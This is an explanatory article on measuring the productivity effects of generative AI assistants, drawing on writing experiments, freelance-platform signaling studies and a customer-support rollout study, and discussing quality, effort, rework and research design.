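# How to Measure What AI Tools Do for Productivity: Quality, Mental Effort and Task Scope

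## What does a productivity figure count?

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Economists use it to follow how well a country, industry or firm turns working time into goods and services, and over long periods it has a lot to do with how well people live. In the United States, the Office of Productivity and Technology at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates the official figures. It divides real output (the quantity of goods and services after removing price changes) by the hours of everyone who worked to produce it, including the self-employed and unpaid family members. The ratio can rise for reasons that have little to do with the workers themselves, such as better machines or management.

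Inside a firm the calculation is usually cruder. A manager counts finished units, such as documents written or customer issues resolved, and divides by time. This kind of count is called an output metric, and it doesn't account for the quality of the units. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that writes guidance for statisticians, observed in its 2001 productivity manual that physical counts such as cars per day suit comparisons between factories but are hard to combine across different products. The same difficulty applies to most office workers, who make many different products in a week.

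Employers now want productivity figures for generative AI assistants, which are programs that produce new text, computer code or images from requests in ordinary language. These assistants run on large language models, software trained on an enormous body of text to predict how writing continues. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) mentions drafting emails and generating presentations as typical professional uses. An assistant can turn rough notes into a readable draft in seconds, but the worker still has to check the draft because it may be fluent and wrong.

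### One writer, four kinds of gain

Suppose a writer produces four reports in an eight-hour day, or half a report an hour, and then gets an AI assistant. The writer might use it to write four better reports, or to write the same four and go home less tired. The writer might also write three and spend the rest of the day on a data analysis that a colleague used to do, or finish all four in six hours and rest for two.

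| What the writer does with the assistant | Reports per paid day | Change per paid day | Change per hour actually worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes four better reports | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes the same four with less strain | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Writes three and does the analysis | 3 | −25% | −25% |
| Writes four in six hours and rests for two | 4 | 0 | +33% |
| Writes six that nobody needed | 6 | +50% | +50% |

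Someone benefits in each of the first four rows, but a manager who counts reports per day would find no gain in any of them and a loss in one.

In principle, economists can account for better reports with a quality adjustment, which counts a better unit as more output than a worse one. If customers paid more for an improved report, statisticians would try to treat the extra money as additional output rather than inflation. But a report that a company writes for its own managers has no price, so somebody has to grade it, and grading has its own difficulties.

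Reduced strain is harder to capture in a productivity figure. The OECD manual warns that labour productivity "only partially reflects" workers' abilities or the intensity of their effort. A writer who finishes four reports in eight hours has the same productivity whether she ends the day exhausted or fresh. In economic theory, easier work might show up in wages. *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1993) pointed out, in discussing office computers, that people may accept lower pay for a more pleasant job. Even then, the benefit would appear in the accounts as a smaller wage bill, not in output per hour.

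The manager counts only reports, so the count leaves out the analysis. Statisticians who measure a whole industry weight each product by its share of the total value of output, and the same could work here if anyone knew the weights. Suppose the analysis is worth as much as two reports. Then the writer's three reports and the analysis are worth five reports, which is 25% more than the previous four, although the count fell by 25%. The colleague also no longer has to do the analysis. If the colleague uses that time to write one more report, the pair produce as many reports as before, and a manager who looks only at the writer would be wrong to see a shortfall.

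If a writer finishes four reports in six hours and rests for the other two hours of a paid eight-hour day, the productivity figure depends on which hours it counts. Output per hour of writing rises by a third, from one half to two thirds of a report, while output per paid hour stays at one half. Economists use "on-the-job leisure" for paid time at work that people do not spend working. Official practice falls between counting only working time and counting all paid time. BLS counts coffee breaks and machine downtime as hours worked but leaves out paid holidays, and the OECD also prefers hours actually worked as its measure of labour. If the writer spends the two spare hours chatting at the desk, a figure on the BLS definition would probably not change. If the employer instead gives the writer those two hours as paid time off, the figure rises by a third, although the writer produces the same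 four reports.

### When the count rises and the value does not

The last row of the table shows the opposite error. Six reports a day counts as a 50% gain even if nobody reads them, or if colleagues have to correct them and the manager records only the writer's hours.

There is some evidence that this happens often. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, use "workslop" to mean AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to do the thinking. In their survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 41% could recall a specific instance that had affected their work, and 53% admitted sending colleagues AI-generated work that was unhelpful, low in effort or low in quality. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* reports the same team's estimate that recipients spent almost two hours on average dealing with each instance.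 These numbers deserve some caution because they rely on people's memories, annoying cases are the easiest to remember, and two of the three researchers work for BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers.

Still, the two-hour figure is useful in the invented case. The writer now produces six reports in eight hours, and a colleague needs two hours to fix each bad one. With one bad report, the team spends ten hours on six reports, a gain of 20% over the original rate. With two, the gain is zero. With three, the team spends fourteen hours and is less productive than it was without the assistant, although the writer's own figure is still plus 50%.

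Adding the repair time to the average does not fully solve the problem, because work also has to wait its turn. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team as a queue in which tasks arrive at random and compete for human attention. A task done with AI takes some checking time and, if an error slips past the check, a further stretch of repair. For a team that supplies one hour of attention per hour, the average wait before anyone starts on a task is

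$$W = \frac{\lambda \, E[T^2]}{2\,(1 - \lambda \, E[T])}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of tasks arriving per hour, $T$ is the human time a task takes, and $E$ stands for the average. Because the formula squares $T$ before averaging, a few very long jobs weigh heavily.

Suppose, for example, that one task arrives every two hours on average, and each takes exactly an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends 24 minutes checking each task, and one task in ten comes back for another four hours of repair. Average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 48, but the average time customers wait for work to start rises from 30 minutes to 52.

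The result reverses when the team is close to overload. If nine tasks arrive every ten hours, the same change cuts the average wait from 4.5 hours to about 3.3, because a stretched team benefits greatly from any reduction in average task time. Bartolucci and Vivo offer a theoretical model and no workplace data, so it is unclear how many real offices would see longer waits. Their advice to record the whole spread of task times, including rework, and not just the mean, seems right either way.

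Scientific publishing is probably the best-documented example of a rising count with doubtful value. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before or without peer review. They used software to detect signs of AI writing in the abstracts. After an author's first paper with such signs, that author's output was 36% to 60% higher than predicted from similar non-users, depending on the repository. Among papers without signs of AI, more complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed outlet. Among AI-assisted papers, it went with a worse chance, so editors can no longer treat polished writing as a rough sign of careful work.

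It would be wrong to dismiss all the extra papers. The increase was largest, between 43% and 89%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, which fits the idea that the tools remove a real difficulty of writing in a second language. However, Kusumegi and colleagues say they cannot establish that the tools caused the increase. For example, a researcher with three nearly finished papers might start using a writing tool that month, but would have posted more papers anyway.

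Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* have risen 42% since the launch of ChatGPT, according to *More Versus Better, Part III*. The journal's AI task force puts most of the rise down to AI-generated text, which it says is of lower quality than human writing. *More Versus Better* (2026), an earlier article by the task force, attributes the rise to the combination of AI and strong pressure on academics to publish. Editors reject most of the AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers, but a university that measured productivity by counting submissions would still record a large increase.

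### The same question about computers

Economists had most of these problems when they studied office computers. Brynjolfsson reviewed studies from the 1980s and early 1990s, many of which found little or no gain from large spending on information technology. Managers said they bought computers to improve quality, variety, response times and customer service, which company accounts and official statistics measure worst. A clothing maker that uses computers to offer more colours and sizes will typically appear less productive than one that makes a single shirt. Brynjolfsson thought mismeasurement was the most likely main explanation, but he also took seriously the possibility that firms had let the technology create slack.

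A second review from the period, Attewell's (1994) *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox*, argued that people with word processors spent the time they saved on polishing documents. In one controlled study in the review, writers on word processors made nearly five times as many changes as writers working by hand. Independent experts judged that fewer than half of the refinements to the text made it easier to understand, and the finished documents were no better overall. The review also covers research on more than a thousand US tax auditors with laptops. Those who used the software more felt that they did better work, but their case files showed no improvement in speed or quality. A writer who reports "four better reports" may therefore be sincere but mistaken, so researchers need stronger evidence of quality than the writer's word.

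### How researchers isolate the effect of a tool

Measuring what an assistant changed requires knowing what the same people would have done without it. Comparing users with non-users is easy but often misleading, because keen or skilled writers may take up the tool first. The comparison then mixes the effects of their keenness or skill with the effect of the tool. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out.

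In a randomised experiment, researchers choose a task with a clear start, finish and product, such as writing a one-page summary from a set of notes. They then randomly assign people to a treatment group that gets the assistant or a control group that does not. With enough people, random assignment spreads skill and enthusiasm about evenly between the groups, so a large gap in their average results is hard to explain by anything except the tool. But because the researchers fix the task in advance, they can't observe whether a writer would have used the tool to take on other work, such as a colleague's analysis.

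Firms seldom assign a new tool to staff at random. More often they introduce it team by team over several months, which researchers call a staggered rollout, and the teams still waiting can serve as the control group. The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose the north office gets the assistant in March and goes from 4 reports per writer per day to 5 by May. The south office, which doesn't get it until June, goes from 4.5 to 4.8 over the same months. Something other than the assistant, perhaps a busy season, probably raised output in both offices. Subtracting the south's rise of 0.3 from the north's rise of 1 leaves an estimated effect of 0.7 reports per writer per day.

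Comparing an office that has the tool with one that doesn't works only if both would have changed by the same amount without it. If managers gave the tool first to teams that were already improving, the estimate of its effect is too high. Researchers therefore check whether the two offices were changing at the same rate in the months before the rollout.

Outside firms, researchers can sometimes study a sudden change in who can use a tool instead of a rollout. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, collected 45 studies of AI use on work tasks and classed 33 as experiments with randomly assigned access and 8 as natural comparisons. The natural comparisons include a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and one that relied on Copilot, a coding assistant, being available for the programming language Python but not for R.

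Quality scores, unlike reports per day, have no obvious unit, so a gain of half a point means little unless one knows how much scores normally vary. Researchers therefore often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely results are spread. If graders' marks have an SD of 1.5 points and an AI assistant raises the average by 0.6 points, the effect is 0.4 SD. If the marks follow a bell curve, that moves an average writer past about 65% of the people who work without the tool.

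A confidence interval gives the uncertainty around an estimate. If a study were repeated many times, the method used to calculate a 95% interval would produce a range containing the true effect about 95 times in 100. An interval from −5% to +20% does not establish whether the tool helps at all. Coupé and Wu put the average gain from AI across their studies at 16.7%, with a margin of error that implies an interval of roughly 11% to 22%. One correction for researchers' tendency to publish striking results lowers the average to 7.4%, while another leaves it unchanged, and their final estimate is about 17%.

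That interval is for the average. Individual estimates vary far more, and about one in six was zero or negative. The average also combines different kinds of measures. Of the studies, 35 measured quantities such as speed or items produced, and 25 measured qualities such as the creativity of a short story, so Coupé and Wu's 17% is not a rise in output per hour. They found weak evidence that the gains in quantity are larger.

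## What did the writing experiments find?

Researchers who test AI on office work still compare their results with an experiment that Noy and Zhang ran in early 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They recruited 453 college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. *Science* published the results that July as *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

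Each participant did two writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release, a short report, a plan for a data analysis or a delicate email. The tasks were meant to take 20 to 30 minutes, and most participants said they had done similar ones in their jobs. Between the two tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and Noy and Zhang told them they could use it on the second task if they found it useful. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a document editor that hardly any of them used, so that both groups had to open an account. Because Noy and Zhang had an earlier text from each person, they could compare how much each person changed, which removes much of the effect of differences in writing skill.

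On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average, and the group with ChatGPT took 11 minutes (40%) less. The ChatGPT group's average grade was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.8 for the control group, which is 18% or 0.45 SD higher. (A chart in the same article shows a gain of 0.41 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.59.) The time saving alone means about two thirds more texts per hour.

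Both figures probably understate what ChatGPT did for the people who used it. A fifth of those who could use it chose not to, and 10% to 20% of the control group used it anyway, which narrows the gap between the groups. More people dropped out of the ChatGPT group (11% against 6%), but Noy and Zhang's checks suggest that this made little difference to the results.

### What the design adds to a stopwatch

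To measure quality as well as speed, Noy and Zhang paid experienced people from the same occupations as the writers to grade the texts as if they had come across them at work. The graders did not know who had used ChatGPT. Three people graded each text and agreed only moderately, so individual grades are noisy, but the noise shouldn't favour either group.

The bonuses helped Noy and Zhang check whether people were only saving effort. Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 for quality. One scheme paid $1 for each grade point, and another paid an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7. If people were using ChatGPT to get away with an adequate text, the extra $3 should have led them to spend some of the saved time improving it, but they saved about as much time under both schemes. They may also have seen no way to raise the grade by working longer, which would fit the evidence on editing below.

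A fifth of the participants had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, with or without ChatGPT, so a gap in grades couldn't come from one group working longer. The ChatGPT users' grades were 0.33 SD higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only about 90 people were in this part of the experiment, and the two groups had also differed on the first task. The estimate is similar in size to the main one, but it is weak evidence on its own.

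Noy and Zhang also tested whether people valued ChatGPT for quality or only for speed. They showed 30% of the ChatGPT group their own text from the first task and let them revise it with the tool. The text was already finished, so using ChatGPT could not save any time. Even so, 19% of these 65 people replaced their text with ChatGPT's and another 17% used ChatGPT to edit it. The rest left their text alone, perhaps because they were happy with it or wanted to finish the survey.

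The average quality gain of 0.45 SD describes neither weaker nor stronger writers well. With ChatGPT, people who had a low grade on the first task generally gained one or two points on the second and finished about ten minutes sooner. People who had a high grade kept it and also saved about ten minutes. Grades on the two tasks were therefore less closely related with ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.41 in the control group.

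### Whose writing did the graders mark?

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) suggests that much of the levelling in simple writing tasks comes from "passive pasting", meaning submitting AI output with little or no change. If most people hand in text from the same chatbot, their own writing skill has little effect on the quality of what they submit.

In Noy and Zhang's experiment, 33% of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first output unedited, and 53% said they had edited before submitting. (In the March 2023 working paper, the unedited share was 68%.) Those who reported editing were active for an average of only 3.3 minutes after pasting in a large block of text, and much of their editing was superficial, such as filling in a placeholder. People who stayed active longer didn't get better grades. Graders also rated raw ChatGPT output as highly as the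 texts people had submitted with ChatGPT's help.

The graders were therefore mostly comparing GPT-3.5's writing with the unaided writing of professionals who were doing a short online task for about $17 an hour. The gain is still real for an employer, who gets a better press release regardless of who wrote it. But it is weak evidence about whether the workers became better writers or how much they contributed.

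Participants' reports suggest more editing than the recordings do. According to the working paper, people without ChatGPT reported spending about a quarter of their time editing. With ChatGPT, that share more than doubled, and the share spent drafting fell by more than half. On a task of about 17 minutes, this implies at least eight minutes of editing, compared with three minutes in the recordings. Some of the difference is probably time spent reading, which doesn't show up in recordings of a text box.

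People enjoyed the task about 0.5 SD more with the AI tool. Their sense of being skilled at it rose by only 0.19 SD, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. Noy and Zhang report that these changes had disappeared two weeks later, and interpret them as first reactions to a new technology.

### What the experiment could not see

The tasks did not require precise facts. Noy and Zhang considered requiring them but thought this would either make the tasks artificial or cost too much in fact-checking. GPT-3.5 often made errors in fluent prose, so a grader with no reason to check a figure could easily have rewarded a press release that contained a false one.

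The tasks also didn't depend on knowledge of a particular employer. The participants were anonymous and came from many firms, so all the instructions had to fit in a short description that anyone could follow or paste into a chatbot. At work, writers often have to find out what the task is first.

Nobody used the texts afterwards, so the results leave out any time that readers would have spent on corrections. Noy said in MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* that the speed gains would probably be smaller in real jobs because people need time to check facts and write prompts.

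Noy and Zhang surveyed the participants again two weeks and two months later to learn whether ChatGPT was useful outside the experiment. At two weeks, 34% of the group that had been given ChatGPT had used it for work in the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. At two months, the figures were 42% and 27%. I think this is decent evidence that people found some value in it, but part of the gap may exist because the ChatGPT group already had accounts and some practice. About a third of the non-users said they didn't know about ChatGPT or had no account.

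People who used the tool at work rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in the experiment. Another third of the non-users said it wasn't useful to them, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their customers or products. In the working paper, participants said they would pay about 0.5% of their monthly salary for access, roughly $30 a month. That seems low for a tool that cuts the time a writing task takes by 40%, perhaps because the question was hypothetical, writing is only part of most jobs, and an employer would keep much of the benefit.

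### Trials with newer models

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to what current tools can do. The 2025 review of AI and jobs found that people reliably worked faster with AI in writing trials, but the quality of their work did not always improve. In one trial it covers, law students using GPT-4, a later model, finished realistic legal writing tasks 22% sooner on average.

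Time savings can also be small. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment that paid some writers for originality and others for technical quality. In the paper's first study, writers with an AI assistant took 18.6 minutes and those without took 20.6, a saving of about 10%. The paper suggests that the rewards discouraged people from relying on the AI to save time, and that reading and revising its output took effort. Noy and Zhang also paid for quality but saw a far larger saving, so the pay can't be the whole explanation.

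Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found large gains in quality with little change in speed. Between September and November 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina read a fictional email from a boss, with a report attached, about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria, and had to reply with a diagnosis and a proposed solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The content of the reply counted for two thirds of the score and the writing for one third.

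Access to the assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people who had completed less than half of a degree and by 0.83 among those with more education, closing about three quarters of the score gap between the two groups. But people with the assistant finished only 1 to 1.5 minutes sooner than the control group, which took between 10 and 11 minutes, a rise of 10% to 17% in replies per hour.

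Of the participants who used the assistant, 64% pasted its full text into their reply, so the quality score may have measured the assistant's work rather than theirs. Cruces and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the assistant once people had submitted the reply, then asking everyone to explain the cause of the problem as if their boss had asked and to answer two multiple-choice questions. The people who had used AI did no worse than the control group. Those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 SD, so at least some of them had taken in what they sent.

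Among the people who got the most help from the assistant, those who worked quickly and those who took longer did about equally well on the reply. On the questions afterwards, the slower ones scored 0.73 SD above people who had used little help and little time, while the quick ones scored only 0.07 SD above them. Participants chose how long to spend, so the slower ones may just have been more diligent. Still, asking writers a few questions about their own text seems an easy way to learn something you can't learn from grading it.

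*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) is the most informative trial on model progress. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their profession, such as revising a financial report, analysing a test of two product versions or evaluating contracts. Merali randomly assigned each person either no AI or one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. Participants earned $15 per task, and another $15 if expert graders gave the work at least 5 out of 7.

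With any of the models, people earned 81% more base pay per minute. Base pay was fixed, so they finished tasks that much faster. Their grades rose from 3.3 to 3.9, or 0.34 SD. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, or two minutes on a 25-minute task. This estimate is only just statistically significant, and Merali's split of it between greater computing power and better methods is too imprecise to rely on heavily.

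The gains were much smaller on tasks that required several steps with other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Grades on those tasks rose by 0.27 points, an increase indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.82 points on analysis and writing tasks. The participants had a plain text chatbot without tools, so Merali warns that the trial may understate what current AI can do on such tasks.

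For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had the models answer alone. The quality of these answers rose steadily with the computing power behind the model, and the best models averaged above 6 out of 7. People working with a model scored about 4.35 whether it was weak or strong. They improved on a weak model's answers, which alone would have earned about 3.5, but made the answers of one of the strongest models worse.

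It's not obvious why. Merali suggests that people settle for a certain standard, or pull a text back towards their own level when they edit it. But an unchanged answer from one of the strongest models would usually have earned the second $15, so many participants must have failed to see how good it was or been reluctant to hand it in. Merali's prompts may also have been better than the participants', in which case quality was lost before any editing. Each model had at most a few dozen users, so a modest upward trend could have gone undetected. Whatever the cause, the gain in such a trial depends on both the people and the tool, and a better model will not necessarily raise it.

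| Trial | AI model | Rise in tasks per hour | Rise in grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | GPT-3.5 | about 67% | 0.45 SD |
| Cruces and colleagues, less education | GPT-4.1 | about 10% | 1.24 SD |
| Cruces and colleagues, more education | GPT-4.1 | about 17% | 0.83 SD |
| Merali | 13 models together | about 81% | 0.34 SD |

The grades in the table are not on a common scale, because each trial had its own tasks and graders, and a standard deviation depends on how varied the people in the trial were. But the balance between speed and quality differs so much between trials that neither column could be used as a measure of the other.

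Most of these trials cover only a short, self-contained text. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) studies documents that are used outside the experiment, applications for permission to test a new drug in people. An experienced assessor scored AI first drafts of two applications on seven qualities, including correctness and completeness, and gave them about 70% and 78% of the possible marks. The drafts put emphasis in the wrong places, and an expert still had to bring them up to the standard for submission. The hours saved on the whole application therefore can't exceed those saved on the first draft, unless the AI draft also makes the later stages quicker.

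### When good writing stops being evidence

A text can be useful partly for what it reveals about the writer. Economists call this kind of evidence a signal. It works when the text takes effort to write, but less effort for writers who have the quality in question. For example, a programmer who understands a job can quickly write a letter that addresses its details. One who doesn't would need much longer, and will probably send every employer the same letter. An employer who can't observe ability directly can therefore still learn something about it from the letter.

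AI makes tailored letters easy for everyone to write, so they no longer show that the writer made an effort. Noy and Zhang anticipated this problem in 2023, pointing out that customers might value a company's messages less once they stopped being evidence of labour and thought.

There is now good evidence of this from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and estimated a freelancer's effort from the time between opening the job post and applying.

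Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on their proposals wrote better-fitting ones, and those with better-fitting proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal one standard deviation better raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. In data from spring 2024 on, the same improvement helped only as much as asking for about $15 less. Proposal scores also no longer predicted five-star ratings, and among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored slightly worse.

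Proposals scored an average of 5.2 out of 18 before ChatGPT, and those written with the AI tool averaged 11.9. An experiment that graded proposals would therefore have found a large improvement in quality, even though employers were learning less from them. A better application helps mainly by making one applicant stand out, so if everyone's application improves, employers are no better at choosing.

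Galdin and Silbert then simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. Freelancers in the top fifth for ability would be hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average pay would fall by 5%, because abler freelancers tend to ask for more and could no longer use proposals to show their ability. The total benefit to employers and freelancers would fall by only about 1%. The simulation is an extreme case, because employers in the real data still gave proposals some weight.

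Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers responded after an AI tool for writing cover letters launched in April 2023. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use it, so the others served as a comparison group. Freelancers sent over 75% of the letters written with the tool within a minute of generating them. Access to the tool made letters match job posts more closely, by an average of 0.16 standard deviations across all letters, including those written without it. After the launch, the link between how well a letter matched the job post and whether the employer replied weakened by 52%.

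People who didn't use the tool lost out as well. The link weakened by 36% for their letters, presumably because employers couldn't tell which letters came from AI and trusted all of them less. Editing still seemed to help. About three extra minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. However, freelancers may have edited most carefully when they were already well suited to the job.

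Cui and colleagues found no change in pay, or in the shares of jobs filled and completed, in the five months after the launch. This is consistent with the simulation, because the same number of jobs can go to different people. When deciding whom to contact, employers gave 22% more weight to freelancers' reputation scores, which summarise their past work on the website. That probably helped employers keep choosing well, but it favours established freelancers over newcomers. Most first-time job seekers and college applicants have no such record.

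## What did the customer-support studies find?

Most writing trials observe people for about an hour, on texts that nobody uses afterward. Customer support leaves a much longer record of real work. Support software stores every message between a customer and a human agent, along with the time it was sent, and companies use these records to judge agents and set their bonuses. Researchers can therefore compare the same agent's work for months before and after the company introduces an AI tool.

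In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-support agents at a large American company that sells business software to small firms. Their data cover 5,172 agents and about 3 million chats between September 2019 and June 2021. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered questions about things such as payroll, tax and lost passwords. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong.

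The tool ran on an early version of GPT, the family of language models that later powered ChatGPT. The tool's developer had trained it further on past support chats, labeled with how long each one took, whether the agent solved the problem and whether the company ranked that agent among its best. During a chat, it suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the agent saw these, and the agent could send, edit or ignore them. Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average.

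The tool went to 1,636 agents, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Each had to attend a three-hour online training session first. Only two people taught these sessions, and the company had bought a limited number of licences, so the tool spread slowly. Managers also avoided training a whole team at once, because customers would have had to wait. Colleagues on the same team therefore got the tool in different months, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison with agents who didn't have it yet.

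### From a 47% gap to a 15% effect

The main measure was the number of customer issues an agent resolved per hour. Agents with the tool averaged 2.5 and agents who never got it averaged 1.7, a gap of 47%. But the agents who got the tool were already averaging 2.0 before they had it.

The estimated effect of the tool was 0.47 more resolutions per hour, or 24%, after controlling for the month and the agent's location. Comparing each agent with their own earlier record reduced the estimate to 0.37, about 19%. Agents also get faster with each month in the job, and controlling for that reduced it to 0.30, which is 15% of the average of 1.97 before the tool. In the 2023 draft of the same study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 14% and 5,179 agents.

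Managers decided who got the tool first, so selection could still have affected the results. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues first looked at a small pilot from August 2020, in which the company randomly chose which of about 50 agents got the tool. They could identify the 22 who got it but not the control group, so they compared the 22 with other agents and found gains of similar size. They also replaced each agent's own start date with the date when the first person on the team started, which is less likely to depend on how well an individual was doing. This gave a larger effect, 0.55 resolutions per hour. Selection by managers therefore doesn't seem to have inflated the 15% estimate.

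### Taking the 15% apart

Resolutions per hour combine how many chats an agent finishes with how often the problem gets solved:

$$\text{resolutions per hour} = \text{chats per hour} \times \text{resolution rate}$$

Before the tool, agents finished 2.4 chats an hour and resolved 82% of them, or 1.97 an hour. With it, they finished 0.37 more chats an hour and the resolution rate rose by 1.3 percentage points, so they resolved about 2.3 an hour, a rise of 17%. This is slightly more than the direct estimate of 15%, probably because some of the subcontractors who employ the agents didn't record resolutions consistently, so the estimates come from different sets of agents. About nine tenths of the gain came from the extra chats.

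Handle time, a standard industry measure of how long a chat lasts from start to finish, fell by 3.7 minutes from an average of 43, or 8.5%. An agent who dealt with one customer at a time would therefore finish about 9% more chats per hour, but the agents finished about 15% more because they also ran more chats at once. Before the tool, an agent finished 2.4 chats of 43 minutes per hour, which is 103 minutes of chat, or about 1.7 customers at a time. Afterwards it was about 109 minutes, or 1.8 customers.

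The company measured customer satisfaction with a net promoter score, which is the percentage of surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the percentage who would not. The score averaged about 80 and hardly changed.

| Measure | Change with the tool | What a manager would conclude from it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handle time | −8.5% | Agents can take about 9% more chats |
| Chats per hour | about +15% | Agents do 15% more, though perhaps less well |
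| Resolution rate | +1.3 points, not significant | The tool makes little or no difference |
| Net promoter score | −0.1 points, not significant | Customers don't notice the tool |
| Resolutions per hour | +15% | Agents solve 15% more problems |

A manager who bought the tool to improve service might have cancelled it after looking at the resolution rate and the customer score. A manager who wanted to cut costs and looked only at handle time would have underestimated the gain by more than a third.

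The finding on resolution rates is less certain than the others. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to +3 points, though the check with team start dates found a larger and statistically significant rise. An algorithm determines the resolution rate from the text of the chat and whether the customer contacts the company again. A tool that changes what agents write could in principle shift this rate without helping them solve more problems.

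### Gains for weaker agents, losses for the best

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents within each employer by speed, resolution rate and customer score over the previous three months. In the lowest fifth, resolutions per hour rose by 36%. In the highest fifth they didn't rise, and the resolution rate and customer score fell slightly. The average customer score across all agents was flat, so it didn't show the decline among the best agents.

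The results by experience were similar. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 resolutions per hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New agents who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 resolutions per hour after two months, while those who did not took eight to ten months.

A likely explanation is that the tool learned the best agents' methods and passed them on, so it helped beginners more than experts, who already used similar methods. The chats fit this explanation. After the tool arrived, weaker agents changed their writing more than strong ones did, and the two groups' messages became more alike.

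It's harder to explain why the best agents got worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the tool's suggestions may have distracted them, or that they may have sent adequate suggestions when they could have written something better. The best agents came to follow suggestions as often as everyone else. Their use of suggestions could eventually weaken the tool too, because it learns from their chats.

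Luck can affect rankings by past performance. Some agents in the top fifth have just had a good quarter and will drop back with or without the AI tool, while some in the bottom fifth will recover. However, raw output per hour rose after the rollout in the top, middle and bottom thirds, whereas luck alone would have lowered it in the top third.

### Did the agents learn anything?

An agent might be faster because the tool writes half the message, or because she has learned how to diagnose a login problem. She keeps that skill when the tool is off, but a company that counts only output can't tell which of the two made her faster.

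The tool sometimes broke down for minutes or hours, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could test whether agents had learned from using it. If agents had learned nothing, their chats during an outage should have taken as long as before they had the tool. This was roughly true in the first month or so. By three months, agents handled chats faster than their old average even when the tool was down. This improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the tool's suggestions often from the beginning, not among those who had mostly ignored them.

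Outages were rare and did not happen at random, and the estimates are noisy. They show a fall in chat length of 15% to 25% during outages, compared with 10% to 15% in normal periods. The larger fall probably reflects a different set of customers. The company recorded resolutions only as a monthly figure for each agent, so there is no data on whether agents solved the problems in those chats.

Montizaan, Özgül and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a financial services company that introduced AI feedback on agents' calls to guide their training. Handling time fell by 10%, and newer staff gained more because they put clients on hold less. Customer satisfaction rose slightly.

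Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used a language model to sort the chats by topic, and found that the tool shortened chats most on moderately rare topics. Half of all chats were about payroll and tax or account access, and these became about 10% shorter with the tool. Chats on moderately rare topics became 14% shorter, and those on the rarest topics 11%. Agents already know how to handle common problems such as resetting a password, and the tool had few past chats to learn from for the rarest ones. Among topics that were equally common overall, the tool shortened chats by 15% on those the individual agent had seen least and by 10% on those the agent had seen most. A trial that gave agents only common questions would therefore find a smaller benefit than the tool has in practice.

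The researchers also had a language model rate agents' English from 1 to 5 on how easy it was to understand and how much it resembled a native speaker's. Both scores improved, especially for agents in the Philippines, although most agents had scored above 4 to begin with. The model's average ratings were close to those of human reviewers on a sample of 100 chats. Because the scores cover everything the agent sent, including text that the tool had written, they are good evidence that customers received clearer messages but much weaker evidence that agents' own English improved.

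### Effects that resolutions per hour leave out

Customers often swear at support agents or type in capitals. To see whether the AI tool changed how customers treated agents, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software to score the tone of every message from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Customers' messages averaged 0.14 before the tool was introduced and rose by 0.18 afterward, about half a standard deviation. Agents' own messages were already at 0.9 and barely changed.

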